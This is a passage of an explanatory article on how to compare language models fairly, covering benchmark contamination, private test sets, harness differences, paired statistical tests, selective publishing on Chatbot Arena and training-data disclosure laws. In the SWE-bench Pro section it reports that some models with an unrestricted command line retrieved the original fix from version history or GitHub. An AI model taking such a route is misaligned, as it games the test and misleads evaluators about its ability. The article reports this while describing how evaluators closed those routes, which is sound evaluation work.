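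The rise to 80.3% also calls for caution. Developers report these scores from their own harnesses, and GPT-5 gained 18 points without any change to the model. If every task that the engineers considered too strict, underspecified or misleading had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%. A model at 80.3% must therefore have solved at least 36 of those tasks, and, as with the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, readers can't tell from the score how it did so.

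The audit covered only the public set, but Scale AI built the other two by largely the same process. If 30% of the 276 commercial tasks are also broken, that is about 83 tasks, and no outsider can check. Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it but doesn't fix its faults. It also hides those faults from the people most likely to notice them, since developers have a strong incentive to find out why their models fail a task.

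A keeper can reduce this problem by periodically retiring and publishing a random sample of its questions, so that outsiders can estimate how many of the remaining ones are faulty. Independent reviewers could also inspect the whole test under a confidentiality agreement. Both options are less trouble than discovering after a year that nearly a third of a benchmark is unreliable.

### RTEB's private datasets

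RTEB, a benchmark for text-embedding models, combined open and private data so that readers could compare the two. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) listed 20 open datasets and 13 private ones at the October launch, covering fields such as law, finance, health care and programming. In each, a model must find the documents that answer a query. The maintainers of MTEB, the older embedding benchmark, ran the private tests themselves and published a description, basic statistics and a few sample items for each dataset. They promised not to publish models trained on the private data. This arrangement is close to the one Truong and colleagues propose.

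The launch article stated that a large drop in score from the open to the private datasets would suggest overfitting, and that some models already showed one. But seven of the 13 private datasets were in German, French or Japanese, while four of the 20 open ones included a language other than English. A commenter on the article noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private data. Such a model's score would drop even if it had never trained on any of the open datasets. RTEB's English-only version is a better basis for this comparison.

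Some of the private data was also only partly private, because the maintainers kept its selection and format secret but not the material. The launch article discloses that one finance dataset came from TAT-QA, a public set of questions about tables and text, and another combined two public collections with 1,300 pairs written by GPT-3.5. The Japanese legal dataset uses the titles of laws on a government website as queries and their texts as the documents to find. A language model trained on that website has probably seen each title directly above its text.

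In early 2026, the maintainers removed the private scores from the leaderboard and recalculated the ranking from the open datasets alone. In their MTEB code change, they described the removal as temporary and linked to an announcement, but gave no reason there. At the end of November, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still carried the notice. The reason affects how far to trust the earlier private scores. A developer's scores would be suspect if it had gained access to the data, but the old scores would still stand if the maintainers were only short of time to run new models.

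RTEB's ranking currently has the weakness it was meant to fix, because developers can train on every dataset that counts toward it. In February 2026, *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reported results on 16 open RTEB datasets and none of the private ones. A reader who sees "RTEB" beside a score should check whether it covers the open datasets, the private ones or both.

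### When the keeper has an interest in the result

NIST does not test products of its own. Scale AI is less independent, because it also sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the tasks it prepares for clients may resemble those in its private evaluations, which would give those clients an artificial advantage. This could happen without anyone leaking a question. If the same specialists write mathematics problems for a client in March and for a test in May, the client's model will have been trained on their style and favourite topics. The effect is similar to practising the format of a test, and a search for overlap would not detect it.

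Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 leads both SWE-bench Pro boards, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025. There is no evidence that the stake affected the scores. Outsiders can rerun only the public set, so the commercial set's result depends much more on trust in Scale AI.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, involved a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were ranked on the test, paid for the problems and had access to most of them, including the solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI held back the solutions to about 50 of them as a check.

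Such a holdout is useful because a model that had memorized the other solutions should do noticeably worse on it. But 50 problems can reveal only a large effect, since a score of 25% would have a standard error of about 6 points. A company that can read the other problems also keeps an advantage over rivals that can't. Even without training on those problems, it can use them to decide which mathematics to teach its model or which of several versions to release.

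Smaller projects can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who wrote RTEB's launch article lists both the benchmark and Voyage AI, a company that makes embedding models, on their Hugging Face profile. This doesn't show that Voyage AI saw the private data, or that the link was connected to the removal of the private scores. People who know enough to build a good benchmark often work for companies that compete on it. Readers need to know about such links, and they need a rule about who may see the questions. RTEB's promise not to publish models trained on the data only partly provides that rule.

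### Sending secret questions to developers

NIST can keep its photographs private because vendors give it their software. Companies with leading language models rarely hand over their models, so whoever keeps a secret test usually has to send them the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes AI tests harder to protect than exams for people. A company that logs requests can store the whole test after one run, while a student may remember only a few questions.

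On SEAL, its general private leaderboards, Scale AI excludes models that may have encountered the questions through an earlier test. This protects each company's first result better than later ones, but excluding every later model from those companies would soon leave the leaderboards without their most important entries. The alternative is a no-retention agreement like the ARC Prize Foundation's.

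When a secret test set is run on a company's model, how much secrecy is lost depends on what the company receives. In SWE-bench Pro, an agent needs the code and the task description, but Scale AI can withhold the grading tests and the original solution. A company that stored everything it received would have the questions but not the answers, though it could still pay programmers to solve them. The commercial set is therefore secret from the public but not necessarily from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models Scale AI has run on it.

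The keeper of a secret test can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, without showing the questions to the model's developer. Comparing such a model with a closed one therefore exposes the questions only to the closed model's developer. If the keeper reuses the test on later versions, that developer has had a chance to prepare for it that the other has not.

### Do secret tests last longer?

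A benchmark is saturated when the top models score too close together for it to tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks it studied. It found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, although keepers hope that secret tests will stay useful for longer. The paper advises benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

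Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support that advice. If two of the four were saturated, about the same share as in the whole sample, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study is consistent with secrecy having no effect or a large one.

The saturation index is also a poor measure of whether secrecy keeps scores honest, as it is meant to. A secret test may saturate because the top models have all mastered the task. If a test leaks, one company may train on it and move far ahead, which would leave the test unsaturated.

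The index also depends heavily on one setting. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best model and the fifth-best by its standard error, but they calculate that error as if the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75% on a test of 1,000 questions, their setting treats the test as having about 32 questions and gives an index of 0.80, or high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives an index below 0.001, which is very low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both settings on their 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

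Their finding that larger tests saturate less follows partly from this formula, since more questions mean a smaller error. It is still a good reason to make secret tests larger, as they are often small because good private questions are expensive. On the 276 commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the difference between two models that each solve about half has a standard error of roughly 4 points. A lead of 3 or 4 points there is weak evidence that one model is better, even if neither company has seen the code.

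## Running the comparison and wording the result

Even if no test question has leaked into the training data, the software that runs the models, luck, or publishing only the best scores can change which model wins.

### Writing down the claim first

Before running anything, an evaluator should write down a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "The version of model A released on 3 November solves more of these 500 tasks than model B when both run in the same harness." "Model A is better at coding" is too vague to test. The plan should also name the tests, the number of attempts per question and the smallest lead that would matter to a user. An evaluator who sees the scores first can, in good faith, find a reason to prefer the prompt or scoring rule under which a favourite wins.

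The evaluator also has to record enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including each model's exact version, the dates of the runs and the settings. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is easy to leave out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives the model's scores at six levels of effort. In one harness they ran from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max", so the name "GPT-6 Astra" alone wouldn't identify what ARC Prize had tested. More effort didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% at "none", twice its score at "low".

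Other details matter less often but are easy to record. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), a benchmark for text-search models, stores the exact version of every dataset. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a report from the Center for AI Safety, gives the processors and memory available for each task and the 100-minute time limit.

### Running every model in one harness

CAIS ran all its models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in a single harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line and no other tools. Its results for two leading models, set beside the developers' own figures and the Scale Labs leaderboard, are hard to reconcile:

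| Who ran the test, and how | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer, in its own setup | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 |
| Scale Labs, in mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 |
| CAIS, in Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 |

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's models do better in OpenAI's own software. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex, and switching to Codex raised the older GPT-5's score by about 25 points. But the Scale Labs result doesn't fit this explanation, because mini-swe-agent is also a plain command-line harness and GPT-5.4 scored highest there.

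Access to the answers may also contribute to the disagreement with Scale Labs. CAIS found that a model with an unrestricted command line could sometimes read the original fix in the project's version history or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses before its final runs. A harness that leaves either route open rewards models that look for the fix. It isn't clear whether this explains the disagreement, since prompts, step limits and reasoning effort may differ too.

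The gaps are even larger on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules and scores how efficiently it plays compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation runs models in two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses each company's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

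ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the adapters and trails it by about 11 without them. The wording includes "probably" because the foundation's table gives one score per model, and Gemini's score matches its adapter figure.

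OpenAI had argued for its own settings before the adapter existed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and automatic summaries, the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

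Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The adapter score is the better guide for someone who will use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's products, because those products include the memory features. A researcher who wants to know how models handle identical information needs the standard harness. But a shared harness can still favor one company's models if it resembles what the company trained them to use, and Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* points out that open models lose points when evaluators use recipes that don't match their training.

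A sensible plan is to run every model in one shared harness, run each in its developer's harness too if the budget allows, and report the two sets of scores separately. The evaluator should give each model the same amount of prompt adjustment, using practice questions rather than the test.

Mixing standard-harness and adapter scores is a mistake. In the ARC Prize results, GPT-5.6 has 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and GPT-6, released two months later, has 99.95% with the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 has 62.7%, so the gain is about 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar complaint about how OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score.

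### Sampling error on 500 questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions in the same harness, and A gets 84% right and B gets 80%. A different set of 500 questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. If the evaluator treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the lead is

√[(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20)/500] ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from roughly −0.8 to 8.8 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points about one time in ten.

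This calculation wastes information, because the models didn't take separate exams. Some questions are easy and both models get them right. Others defeat both. These questions can't favour either model, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose the evaluator goes through the results question by question and finds this:

| | B right | B wrong |
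| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 380 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 |

The models disagree on 60 questions, and A wins 40 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen only about one time in 70. Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total. The standard error of the lead is then

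√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n = √(60 − 0.8)/500 ≈ 0.015

The lead is still 4 points, but its interval now runs from 1 to 7. The two scores are unchanged, and the evidence went from inconclusive to fairly strong only because the evaluator compared the answers one by one.

Pairing helps most when the models tend to miss the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 148 of the 500 questions, and the formula would give the original 2.4 points. In practice, good models tend to fail on similar questions, so pairing usually helps.

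The evaluator needs each model's result on every question to do this, and a published percentage doesn't include those results. This is a strong reason to rerun a rival model even when its developer has reported a score on the same test.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. With several attempts per question, the evaluator averages each model's attempts, takes the difference between the models on each question, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error. Extra attempts reduce the noise from the models' own variation, but they don't make 500 questions more representative of the subject. If 100 coding tasks all come from one project, a model that knows the project gains on all of them, and the formulas above make the interval too narrow. Resampling whole projects instead of single tasks corrects for this.

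Confirming a small lead takes far more questions than most benchmarks have. If two models disagree on 12% of questions, as in the example, a 1-point lead reaches 1.96 standard errors only with about 4,600 questions. Secret and fresh tests often have a few hundred tasks, which is too few to confirm a lead that small.

The interval covers only chance. It would be just as narrow if overlap with A's training data had produced the whole lead.

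### How comparing many models produces false leads

A leaderboard with ten models contains 45 pairs. Suppose all ten are equally good, and an evaluator calls a lead real if two equal models would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time. On average, just over two of the 45 pairs will meet this test by chance. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one pair meets it is about 63%.

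The top score in a table of many models tends to be too high. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% on a 500-question benchmark, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest score will be 2.8 points too high on average. If someone chooses to compare first and last place after seeing the scores, they are testing the pair whose gap is most likely to be exaggerated by chance.

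The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With all 45 pairs, a lead has to be about 3.3 standard errors to count, instead of 1.96. With one new model against nine rivals, which is what most announcements involve, it has to be about 2.8. A's paired lead over B is 2.6 standard errors, so it would count if the evaluator had planned only that comparison in advance, but would narrowly fail if B were one of nine rivals. The correction is somewhat too strict because the comparisons overlap, but it's easy to apply and hard to abuse.

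### Publishing the best of many scores

Testing many versions of one model and publishing a single score has much the same effect, except that readers never see the other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected results from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 private Meta versions before Llama 4, plus 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They also found ten from Google and none from academic labs.

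Chatbot Arena converts users' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model. An AI model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues created versions of a model whose true abilities varied around a score of 1,200, and published only the highest result. With 20 versions, that result was about 50 points higher than a single submission's. Elsewhere, they summarize the gain as about 100 points with only ten versions. These figures can't both be right, because the expected gain grows with the number of versions.

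Arena, as the organization behind the site is now called, replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions vary, and that the researchers had picked that spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the versions are equally good. The standard error of a score after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

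The two estimates differ mainly because Singh and colleagues let the versions differ in real ability. Some of the gain from choosing the best version is then a real improvement, and Arena says that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That's a fair point about the model users receive, but a weaker defence of the ranking, because a company with 27 tries can outrank a company with equally good models and one try. The versions that do best are also the ones Arena's voters like most, and they may not be better at anything else.

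The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise because the intervals around their scores overlap. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score exploits this noise.

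Arena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so luck from the testing period fades. This doesn't happen on an ordinary benchmark. If a developer tries 27 versions on the same 500 questions and publishes the best score, that score keeps whatever boost it got from luck, unless the developer tests the chosen version again on questions it didn't use for choosing.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt its users send, while others may have to ask for a 20% sample. The researchers also trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5%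 to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself, but it's good evidence that prompts from a test's own users are valuable training data, and an outsider can't tell how much of this data a rival used.

Most of the researchers work at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to users less often than commercial rivals. They asked Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three per developer.

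Arena announced milder changes. It would state openly that any developer may test several versions before release, and it would mark retired models. If more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A developer testing ten equally good versions would avoid the label, but with 2,000 votes each, the top-scoring version would start about 12 points too high by luck. Arena would also leave the scores of the unreleased versions unpublished. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had criticized Arena's first response for not addressing this, because those scores would help outsiders judge how well a company builds models.

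Retrying only the failures is another way to report the best of several attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play the public games in their own harness. They then had Claude Fable 5 replay every game on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They state this rule openly, and the harness clearly helped a great deal. But the rule uses the game's score to decide when to try again, and a user with a real task has no such score. The 99% therefore overstates what the same setup would achieve on a first attempt.

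### Scores without the suspect items

When some questions have probably leaked, an evaluator can publish a second score that leaves them out. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants this to be routine, under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Developers already acknowledge the problem in notes. By Ganhotra's account, OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorization, and a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 release mentions screens that flagged some problems in three coding benchmarks. Readers can't work out from an asterisk how much the score would change without the leaked questions.

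In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed every task flagged by its memorization filter from all models' scores, so the models were still compared on the same tasks. Suppose the filter flags 50 of the 500 tasks in the example, and A solved all 50 while B solved 40. On the remaining 450, A scores 82.2% and B 80.0%, so A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.2.

That smaller lead isn't necessarily more accurate. A filter that looks for copied solutions will mostly flag tasks that a model solved, and some of those tasks have one obvious solution that any good programmer would write. A stronger model solves more tasks, so it gets more false flags. Removing those tasks penalizes the model for solving them.

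An evaluator can measure this error by running the same filter on tasks newer than the model. If the filter flags 10% of the old tasks and 6% of the new ones, more than half of its flags on the old tasks are probably false alarms. The cut-off is also a judgment. Anthropic used 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lower cut-off would have removed more leaked tasks but also more clean ones. It's best to fix the cut-off before looking at the ranking, then report the lead at a few others as well. A lead that holds at all of them is much more convincing than one that holds only at the cut-off used for the headline result.

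Where the training data is public, the evaluator can instead flag questions by their similarity to it, which outsiders can't do for a closed rival. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of short programming problems, in which models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Flagging by similarity avoids selecting questions by success, although common problems may also be easier.

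### Matching the sentence to the finding

Tateno's account of HAKARI-Bench is a good model for wording a result because it gives the number, what the number covers and a use it doesn't support. The benchmark shrinks 35 search benchmarks into small ones that are quick to run. Tateno reports that its ranking of models agrees closely with three full-size evaluations, with a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Tateno limits this claim to the models and tasks that HAKARI-Bench shares with those evaluations, and says that the benchmark helps with choosing models quickly but is "not a replacement for full evaluation".

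In the same form, the result for A and B might be: "In November, model A solved 84% of 500 public tasks and model B solved 80% in the same harness. A's lead was 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. A's developer doesn't disclose its training data. If that data includes 20% of the test tasks, the overlap could account for the whole lead."

The table gives a sentence for each kind of finding, ordered roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest. B's training data is known to exclude the test, and A's is undisclosed unless the row says otherwise.

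| Finding | Sentence it permits |
| --- | --- |
| A's developer reports a higher score than B's, each in its own harness | "A's developer reports a higher score on this public test." |
| A leads on a public test in a shared harness, but the interval includes zero | "We found no reliable difference on these questions." (This doesn't mean that A and B are equally good.) |
| A leads on a public test in a shared harness, and the interval excludes zero | "A scored higher on this public test. Overlap with its training data may explain some or all of the lead." |
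| A leads on the full test and on the items left after removing suspect ones | "A scored higher, and its lead doesn't depend on the items we flagged." |
| A leads in its developer's harness and B leads in the shared one | "A does better with its developer's software, and B does better under identical conditions." |
| A's score falls more than B's from a public test to a closely matched new one | "A's public score is probably inflated compared with B's." |
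| B leads on a public test in a shared harness, and the interval excludes zero | "B is better than A at this kind of task, and overlap is unlikely to explain its lead." |
| A leads on a test newer than both models, or on a secret one that neither developer has seen | "This version of A is better than this version of B at new tasks of this kind." |
| A leads on several such tests in different formats | "This version of A is better at this skill." |
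| A and B are two methods, trained on the same data with similar computation and tuning, and A leads in repeated training runs | "A is the better method for this amount and kind of data." |

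## What developers would have to disclose

A developer could settle many doubts about its scores by publishing more about its training data. This table ranks five things it could publish, starting with the one that would help an evaluator least:

| What the developer publishes | What an evaluator could conclude | What the developer could still hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cutoff | Whether a newer test is fresh for the model | Overlap with any older test |
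| List of sources | Whether the developer deliberately trained on a named dataset | Test questions that a web crawl picked up |
| Overlap figures for each test, with the method | How much overlap could have raised each score | Reworded copies, and tests it didn't check |
| Search service over the training data | The same for any test, including reworded questions | Data that the service doesn't cover |
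| The training data itself | All of the above, and whether a method is better, by training another method on the same data | Data missing from the release |

Which disclosure matters most depends somewhat on the test. For questions written last month, a reliable training cutoff is enough to rule out overlap. For a public test that is several years old, the cutoff doesn't help, so the overlap figure is the most important.

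Suppose a rival with undisclosed training data scores 84% on an old public test, and a model that never trained on the test scores 80%. If 20% of the test questions were in the rival's training data, that could account for its whole lead. If its developer reported finding only 3% of them there, the rival's accuracy on the other questions would have to be at least 83.5%, and most of the lead would remain. The reported figure is only as reliable as the developer's search, and text matching mostly misses reworded and translated questions.

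An overlap figure is more useful if the developer also names the overlapping questions, because an evaluator can then drop them for every model. Developers can also retest their own models without those questions. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and that Alibaba built a strictly filtered test set to see whether Qwen2's scores fell.

A search service would let anyone submit a passage and learn whether the training data contains it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this "membership access". Evaluators could search for their own rewordings of test questions and wouldn't depend on the developer's choice of tests or thresholds. Tools such as Infini-gram mini already offer this kind of search for public web collections. But evaluators with a secret test would have to show its questions to the developer to search for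 them.

Researchers can test claims about methods only if they have the training data. Publishing the data doesn't replace the developer's own search for benchmark questions, though. Soofi's team published nearly all of its data, and outsiders then found GPQA questions that the team had missed.

### Two audits of current practice

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues checked one leading model from each of 30 developers. They searched papers, technical reports and company websites for words such as "contamination" and "overlap". A developer passed if its training data was public, or if it had published meaningful overlap figures and described its method. Nine passed. Four had released their data, while OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, had published overlap figures and their method.

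The standard was easy to meet because the researchers didn't judge the quality of the methods. OpenAI passed although it had analysed only six of the eight public tests on which it reported GPT-4's scores. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Alibaba and Writer published their figures only after the researchers asked for them. Writer ran a script supplied by the researchers over its pretraining and instruction-tuning data, and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets.

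*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases against 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what AI developers disclose. No release met the indicator covering train-test overlap.

The audits disagree mainly because they set different standards. To meet the index's indicator, a developer must report the overlap with its training data for every test of ability on which it publishes a score, and explain its method. Llama 3.1 failed because Meta published figures for 15 tests but left others out. Releasing the training data isn't enough either, since readers would have to search it themselves. Pythia, OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 appear in both audits, and all four passed in 2024 and failed in 2026.

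The 2026 audit also covered only the pretraining of models with downloadable weights, so it did not assess the leading products of OpenAI or Anthropic. The fall from nine passes to none is not evidence that developers have become more secretive.

Islam and Zaman also looked for a decline by comparing 24 pairs of successive releases from the same model families. Across all 24 indicators, the newer releases lost credit 38 times and gained it 28 times. Total scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its first model to 3 for V4-Flash. Meta's first Llama report named seven sources and gave the share of each, such as 67% from Common Crawl, while its later reports gave only broader descriptions.

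This is fairly weak evidence of a decline. If scores were as likely to rise as to fall, at least 11 of the 17 changes would be falls about one time in six. Older models also had longer to accumulate documentation, because the audit counted whatever was available in 2026. No score fell because of the overlap indicator, since no release had ever met it. The audit is better evidence that disclosure isn't improving.

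### How MTEB's first filter punished disclosure

Developers have little reason to report overlap between their training data and a benchmark if readers assume that undisclosed data has none. MTEB is a text-embedding benchmark whose maintainers made this mistake when they introduced the zero-shot score, the share of the benchmark's datasets that a model did not train on. Chung and colleagues explain that the leaderboard's first filter showed only models that scored 100% or had unknown training data.

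Suppose the best model on the 56 English datasets had trained on two of them, giving it a zero-shot score of 96%. The filter would hide the model if its developer named the two datasets, but would leave it at the top if the developer disclosed nothing. A rival developer whose model had trained on all 56 could also keep it visible by disclosing nothing.

Users complained that the filter penalized transparency by hiding strong models whose developers had been honest. The maintainers replaced it with what Chung and colleagues call a more granular approach, under which models don't lose their place because of honest disclosures and readers get context for the scores. Developers who submit a model can list the datasets it trained on and which split of each they used.

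The change removed the worst penalty for disclosure but probably not the whole incentive to withhold training details. A developer that discloses heavy training on the benchmark gets a low zero-shot score, while one that discloses nothing gets no score. Many readers will hold the low score against the honest developer. Writer took a similar risk when it published its training data's overlap with 13 test sets, since most of its competitors had published nothing comparable.

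A leaderboard could reverse the incentive to stay silent by assuming that developers trained on every benchmark dataset unless they disclose otherwise. If MTEB gave every silent developer a zero-shot score of 0%, any developer that had avoided even one dataset would gain by saying so. As more developers disclosed, readers would have better reason to suspect the rest. The assumption would be unfair to a developer that can't document its data, but that developer's model is harder to assess. It would also reward lying, so the leaderboard would need a way to check disclosures.

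### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". According to Shen and colleagues, the Commission's power to fine companies over these summaries began in August 2026.

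The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright and data-protection law, so it isn't designed to show whether training data overlaps with tests. The collection dates in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra are useful to evaluators, but the amounts of text are too large for a summary to show whether a test was included. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would make up less than one part in 100 million of the more than 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI reports.

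California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, to post documentation of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the documentation must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal data, when the data was collected, the use of synthetic data, and how and why the developer cleaned the data.

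None of the 12 topics is test overlap. The closest is data cleaning, because a developer that removed test questions from its training data might say so there, but it wouldn't have to say which tests it searched for or how many questions it found.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the law's text, which says that training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning". Read literally, this means that a developer's documentation should also cover the datasets it used for tests. A summary could therefore name GPQA only because the developer tested the model on it, and a reader might not be able to tell whether the model had also learned from it.

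The large companies have disclosed much less than that. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's response as a short document with high-level descriptions, and Google's as a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail. A single statement covering many products doesn't show what any one model was trained on. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's statement dates the start of its data collection to around 2018, but an evaluator needs to know when collection ended for a particular model.

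The law remains in force while a court considers a challenge to it. xAI, which develops Grok, sued California in December 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

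### Why developers object

xAI's main argument is that its choice of training data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its appeal, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

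According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, California's legislature replaced a requirement to describe each dataset with one for a high-level summary, partly because detailed descriptions might let competitors work out the exact data used. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), says developers may struggle to assemble complete documentation of their datasets.

These are good reasons not to publish the training data and reasonable ones not to publish a detailed list of sources. They are much weaker reasons to withhold overlap figures, from which competitors would learn very little. Calculating these figures is also manageable, since Writer did it with a script written by outsiders, though searching a much larger collection would take more computing.

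### Would stronger disclosure laws work?

Shen and colleagues identify three problems with current laws on data transparency. The first is that the information a law requires developers to disclose is often not enough to achieve the law's purpose. For example, people who want to know whether a company trained on their book need to search the data, and neither law provides for this. Evaluators need the same kind of search to check whether a test question was in the data, but a description of the cleaning process is enough if they only want some assurance that the developer tried to remove test questions.

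AB 2013 doesn't make any agency responsible for enforcing it, and the consumer law that California would probably use has a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that a company may find it cheaper to break AB 2013 than to publish facts that help copyright owners sue it. In the EU, fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

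Lawmakers often hold up food labels as a model for AI disclosure. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for food labels nevertheless gave up random checks. AI disclosures are harder to check, because inspectors can buy food to test but can't buy a company's training data.

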